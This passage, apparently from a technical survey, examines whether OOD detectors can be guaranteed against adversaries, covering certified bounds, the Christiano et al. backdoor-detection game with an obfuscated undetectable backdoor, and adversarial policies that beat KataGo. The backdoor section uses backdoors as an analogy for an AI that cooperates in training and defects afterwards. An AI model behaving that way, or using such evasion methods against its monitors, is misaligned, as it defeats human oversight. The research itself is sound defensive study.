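(1 + M·b) / (M·(1 + b)).

With ten classes, the bound is 10.9% for b = 0.01 but 55% for b = 1, so it is useful only where the outlier model clearly dominates, which it may not do for unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. Meinke and Hein tested the bound on balls around images of random noise. For every other detector they tested, they found images within these balls that fooled it on at least one dataset.

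### Certifying the neighbourhood of an outlier

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove an upper limit on a network's confidence throughout small neighbourhoods of more realistic outliers. They start with the range of each pixel's values and calculate a range for each unit's output, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges at the last layer give the upper limit on confidence, which can be much too high because the calculation treats each unit's inputs as if they could vary independently.

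During training, the network learns to lower this limit on example outliers. One CIFAR-10 network is certified to have confidence below 22.7% on every image whose pixel values are all within 0.01 of those in a photograph of a chimpanzee. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

The table shows results for outlier datasets that weren't used in training, and pixel values range from 0 to 1. The attacked AUC is the detector's AUC under the strongest attacks Bitterwolf and colleagues tried. The guaranteed AUC is a lower bound on the detector's AUC under any attack within the allowed change.

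| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Allowed change | AUC without attack | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

Apart from sampling error, the worst-case AUC lies between the last two columns. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an adversary can make the detector slightly worse than guessing with barely visible changes. For digits and letters, the gap between the columns is so wide that the guarantee is almost no help in estimating how badly the detector could fail.

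The certified CIFAR-10 network classified 90.1% of familiar images correctly, compared with 90.7% for ordinary outlier exposure. A network trained with the same kind of bound to resist changes to familiar images reached only 71.2%, even for slightly smaller changes. Certified detection therefore seems to sacrifice far less accuracy than certified classification. This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem, which concerns changes to familiar inputs, around which a network has to be confident about one class and may have to be confident about another nearby. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider changes to outliers, around which a network can remain uncertain, so a network certified their way may still confidently classify an altered cat as a dog.

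The certificates also cover only the neighbourhoods of outliers that someone has checked, and an adversary can start from any other outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Meinke and Hein's guarantees were vacuous when every pixel can vary slightly. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, broke two earlier defences with better attacks and built a classifier that combines certified detection with high accuracy and avoids overconfidence far from the data. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, extended certification to any network architecture without extra training, but their guarantee covers only a ball around a given input.

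### When the adversary has tampered with the model

An adversary who can modify the model itself may plant a *backdoor*, a change that makes the model misbehave on a secret trigger input and behave normally almost everywhere else. Earlier cryptographic work showed that a defender who examines only the model may be unable to tell that it has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether the defender can at least recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define a game for a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

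1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a tampered function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

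The defender sees a full description of the function and can compute its outputs on more random inputs. Christiano and colleagues call the class defendable for a given ε if some defender wins with high probability against every attacker.

The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger first, f could be the function that outputs 1 on the trigger, and f* could output 1 on a different random input. The defender would then see an ordinary function with an ordinary input in both cases and could only guess, even though the class has a VC dimension of 1.

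A defender with unlimited computing power can judge inputs with few errors if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. It computes the function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses them to predict the answer on the input it has to judge. If the function has been tampered with, the sample probably contains none of the altered answers, so the prediction usually matches the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. For d = 10 and ε = 0.000001, its chance of being wrong is at most about 0.015%.

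If ε is about 1/d or larger, the attacker can take d inputs that the class shatters, label them at random to get the original function, and flip the trigger's label. The tampered function is then as random as the original, so the defender can only guess. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible probability of winning is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant multiple of d·ε. Without limits on computation, backdoor detection therefore depends on the VC dimension in much the same way as learning does.

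### Detection with limited computing power

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use it to make the predictions, so detection is efficient too. But efficient detection doesn't guarantee efficient learning, at least when the functions have access to a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions, each with one specially coded exception. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but a defender can detect the trigger by checking whether the input is the exception.

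Decision trees are a more natural example of detection that takes little compute. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth k receives one input in 2^k. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change at most one answer in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). The original and tampered trees give different answers on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. For this group of inputs to be small enough, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 40.

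The trigger was random when the attacker chose the original tree, so the chance that it reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more in that tree is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If it reaches a shallower leaf there, its leaf in the tampered tree must be deeper than 20. A defender that flags any input reaching depth 20 or more therefore has false-alarm and miss rates of at most about 0.1%. Detecting a wrong answer is easier here than learning the right one, because the defender only has to run the tree once, whereas learning the tree requires many examples.

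For general programs, detection can be infeasible even when the data contain enough information. Christiano and colleagues prove this for logic circuits whose size grows polynomially with the number of input bits, n, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The original circuit computes a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker replaces the key with one that works everywhere except at the trigger, and stores the wrong answer for the trigger separately. Obfuscation, which hides how a circuit works without changing what it computes, then conceals the change. The tampered function differs from the original on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, so a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always detect the trigger. But no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. It is still unknown whether detection is feasible for much shallower circuits,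 which are also hard to learn.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training but stops when it detects that training is over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though it could produce a model that is hard to understand for other reasons. Their game also leaves out the training data and the record of how the model developed, which a real defender might have. The defender in their construction could easily recognise the trigger if it had the original key. But the positive results assume that the trigger is random, and nothing in training guarantees that the inputs on which a system misbehaves are random.

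## Can an agent be guaranteed to notice every state an adversary can reach?

An opponent in a game can determine which states the agent faces through legal moves alone, without altering the agent's inputs or tampering with its model. Many game-playing agents learn by *self-play*, in games against copies of themselves, so they train on the states that their own style of play produces. A detector fitted to those games treats the same states as familiar. A new opponent can steer the game into different states, and so choose the distribution of OOD inputs that the detector faces.

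### Why a low average miss rate is not enough

Suppose an agent always answers the same moves in the same way, and its opponent has ten options on each turn. After the opponent's third move, the game can be in any of 1,000 states. If all of them are unfamiliar and the detector misses one, its miss rate is 0.1% against opponents who move at random, but 100% against an opponent who plays the three moves that lead to that state. Opponents have far more options in Go, with about 130,000 ways to play their first two moves on a full-size board.

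A guarantee for every OOD distribution may not help either, because the opponent can choose a state after training. Fang and colleagues average the risk over training samples. Suppose there are 1,000 unfamiliar states, and every training sample leads to a detector that misses exactly one of them, with each state missed equally often. For any state fixed before training, the probability of a miss is 0.1%, so the average risk is low for every OOD distribution. But every trained detector misses one state, and an opponent who can study the detector will find it.

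An opponent who can't look inside the detector can search for missed states by trial and error. With a miss rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent attempts find at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and 3,000 attempts find one with probability about 95%. If the agent plays badly in that state, never changes and doesn't randomise its moves, the opponent can repeat the same moves and succeed every time.

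The agent would need a miss rate of about one in 100 million to keep an adversary's chance of finding a missed state below 1% over a million attempts. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would have to test about 300 million unfamiliar states without a miss. Even that result wouldn't cover an adversary who learns from each attempt, because those attempts don't come from a fixed distribution.

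### How attackers beat KataGo

Each of the 361 points on a full-size Go board is empty or holds a black or white stone, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷², possible arrangements. Many of these break the rules, but there are still far too many legal ones to visit. The exception that Fang and colleagues found for finite sets of inputs therefore gives no practical guarantee for Go.

An agent's *exploitability* is how much more an opponent can gain by playing perfectly against that agent than it would if both sides played perfectly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that researchers can compute it exactly for some small games but not for Go. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If it wins, the agent has a weakness, but if it loses, a better attacker might still win.

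The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and in the game it could only place stones or pass. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, then ones with more search.

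The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that lets KataGo pass only when passing cannot change the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the version of KataGo with the rule, leads it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already stronger than the best humans, but this *cyclic* attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Both attackers play Go so badly that they lose to human amateurs.

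KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. An alarm based on this estimate would usually have come too late to save the ring. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it collapsed, which a monitor could perhaps use.

A human can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

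### Defences against newly trained attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from cyclic positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could also withstand new attackers.

They tried two more defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results for attackers trained or retrained against each version.

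| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
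| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack was new, but most of the others were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues say a human would hardly notice the differences between these rings and would find them about equally easy to defend against. Training KataGo against one kind of ring did little to help it against the next.

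The defences did make attacks require more computing power. A new attacker, trained after the nine rounds with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds did much better at high visit counts, but it needed 26% of the program's computing power.

In one sense these games directly demonstrate OOD failure, because games against an attacker produce a different distribution of positions from self-play. But it is often unclear why a particular trick works. For example, one attacker passes until move 9 before placing its first stone. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, suggests that the small number of stones may push KataGo "off distribution", but also that the delay may just suit the attacker's style elsewhere on the board.

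Later work has made the attack less successful by changing the network's architecture, but has not stopped it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks trained on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The original cyclic attacker played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. It succeeded 70.4% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

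The mixed network recognises rings better, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against it. Retraining the attacker can make a large difference. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer at 512 visits, while the retrained one won 78% even at 65,536 visits.

KataGo's training site also announced strong new networks in March and April 2026. The newest network in the table is from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for these later ones.

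The Go results show that an agent far stronger than any human can still play terribly in states an opponent can reach. They don't test the impossibility theorems, because KataGo has no OOD detector and we can't tell from the games whether one would have caught the rings.

There is some evidence that the network may contain the information needed to detect cyclic positions. Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. They found strong differences in a few channels of one layer, and training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. But the researchers already knew which pattern to look for, and a detector trained only on ordinary games would not have that guidance.

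### Which guarantees are still possible

**Checking every state** works when the state space is small. At a million positions a second, a computer could go through every colouring of a 5×5 Go board in about ten days, but a 6×6 board would take nearly 5,000 years. The full state also includes the history of the game, because the rule against repetition makes some moves illegal depending on what happened earlier. The gift attack exploits this dependence.

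Even a small Go board is hard to analyse thoroughly. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a collection of analysed openings about 70% larger than the previous version. Most lines previously thought to be draws still appear to be draws, but the evaluations of some other variations changed greatly.

Engineers can reduce the work by checking only the states an opponent can reach against the agent's actual policy. If the agent doesn't randomise and the opponent has ten options on each of six turns, there are only a million games to check. An agent with a small enough task can therefore have a complete guarantee, although engineers have to check again whenever its policy changes.

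Designers can sometimes prove something about an agent's actions. For example, the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early applies in every state an opponent can reach, and nobody had to list those states or decide which were familiar. KataGo was only slightly weaker with the rule, winning 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. But such a rule prevents only the mistake it describes, and the next attacker found a different one.

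**Proving a separation.** A detector can be reliable if there is a known gap between familiar states and dangerous ones. Suppose a machine normally runs below 250 degrees, is safe below 300, and has a sensor accurate to within 20 degrees. An alarm set to sound at a reading of 275 catches every dangerous temperature and never sounds during normal operation. The guarantee comes from knowing the machine's physics and the sensor's accuracy. Go has no such gap on the board, since one stone can turn a harmless shape into a closed ring. A gap might exist in some network's features, but someone would have to prove that every dangerous position lies beyond it.

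The bounds on mistakes for learners that abstain under adversarial injections hold even when an opponent picks most of the inputs, because the learner changes after each mistake and the opponent can't keep winning the same way. A frozen agent lacks this protection, and Wang and colleagues assume a frozen agent in their attacks.

These bounds are hard to apply to a game, however, because they assume that the inputs the adversary didn't choose are independent draws from one distribution. Blanchard and colleagues show that a random order is enough for some of their results if the adversary fixes its inputs beforehand, but positions in a game don't come in random order, because each one follows from the last. The agent also needs a harmless way to abstain, but a Go player who passes gives the opponent a free move.

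An agent doesn't need a harmless way to abstain in every state if it never enters a state from which it couldn't get to safety. For example, a vehicle that must never hit a pedestrian while moving needs enough clear road to stop. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it stops in two seconds and 10 metres. If pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, one could come 4 metres closer in that time, so the vehicle needs 14 metres of clear road.

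Now suppose a simple program overrules the main agent and brakes whenever the agent's next action could leave the vehicle with less road than it needs to stop. If the vehicle starts with enough room, it will still have enough after every permitted action, so it can always brake safely. This holds however unreliable the main agent is and however unfamiliar the state is in other respects, provided the program measures distance and speed correctly and the assumed limits are true. A cyclist approaching at 8 metres per second would break the guarantee. Allowing for cyclists would restore it, but the vehicle would then need 26 metres and would have to drive more slowly in traffic.

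This is much better than calling the fallback only when a detector flags a problem. KataGo's own estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture, when no fallback could have saved the ring. But the approach needs a provably safe fallback, and for an agent with a broad task it may be very hard even to say which states are safe.

### Does the agent have to notice unfamiliar states at all?

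The best reply to the pessimistic conclusion is that an agent needs to notice only the states in which it would act badly. Most positions in the middle of a Go game are probably new, and KataGo plays nearly all of them very well. A detector that flagged every new position would interrupt almost every game for no benefit. Similarly, Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't.

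The reply is also right that the impossibility proofs leave out information an agent may have. They rely on two worlds that are indistinguishable given the training data, but Go has known rules, so there is only one world. The right move in any position can be calculated from the rules, and search does part of that calculation during play. The limit on a Go program is therefore computing power, and no theorem about missing OOD data rules out a program that never blunders.

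But none of the defended programs met the human-robust standard, and more search has reduced the weakness without removing it. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to 1 million visits lowered the cyclic attacker's win rate from 97% to 82%, and 10 million visits brought it to 72%. At that level, a single move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the paper by Wang and colleagues, includes positions from five games in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits. This is probably because the search relies on the same network whose mistake it has to correct. If the network rates the saving move as poor and the ring as safe, the search spends few visits on the moves that would expose the error.

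Noticing bad actions may be no easier than acting well, either. Suppose a Go detector flags every move that gives up a winning position and always accepts at least one move that doesn't. A player in a winning position could check the board's 361 points and the option to pass, play any move the detector accepts, and still be winning after the opponent's reply. Repeating this would win the game. The detector would therefore let anyone who was already winning play perfectly, much as Tramèr's construction turns a robust detector into a robust classifier. A weaker detector that judges only the move the agent intends to play might be easier to build, but the agent would then need something else to do when the detector flags that move.

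Feedback looks more promising. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding it. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to beat them. A program that kept learning while an attacker was still searching might make attacks take too much computing power to be worthwhile, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training on adversarial positions could plausibly have that effect. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the program during an attack, or training it with methods that maintain a population of strategies, but they tested neither. These approaches would make bad states harder to find but wouldn't guarantee that none is left. They also require the agent to survive its mistakes, which is easy in Go but may be impossible for a vehicle.

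The reply is even weaker when nobody knows the rules. An agent in the physical world usually searches with a model of its environment, and if that model comes from the same data as the agent's other knowledge, the agent again can't tell which of the two worlds it is in. For example, a simulator fitted to the old records of one of Zheng and colleagues' power grids couldn't show whether the grid will stay stable under new conditions, however long it ran.
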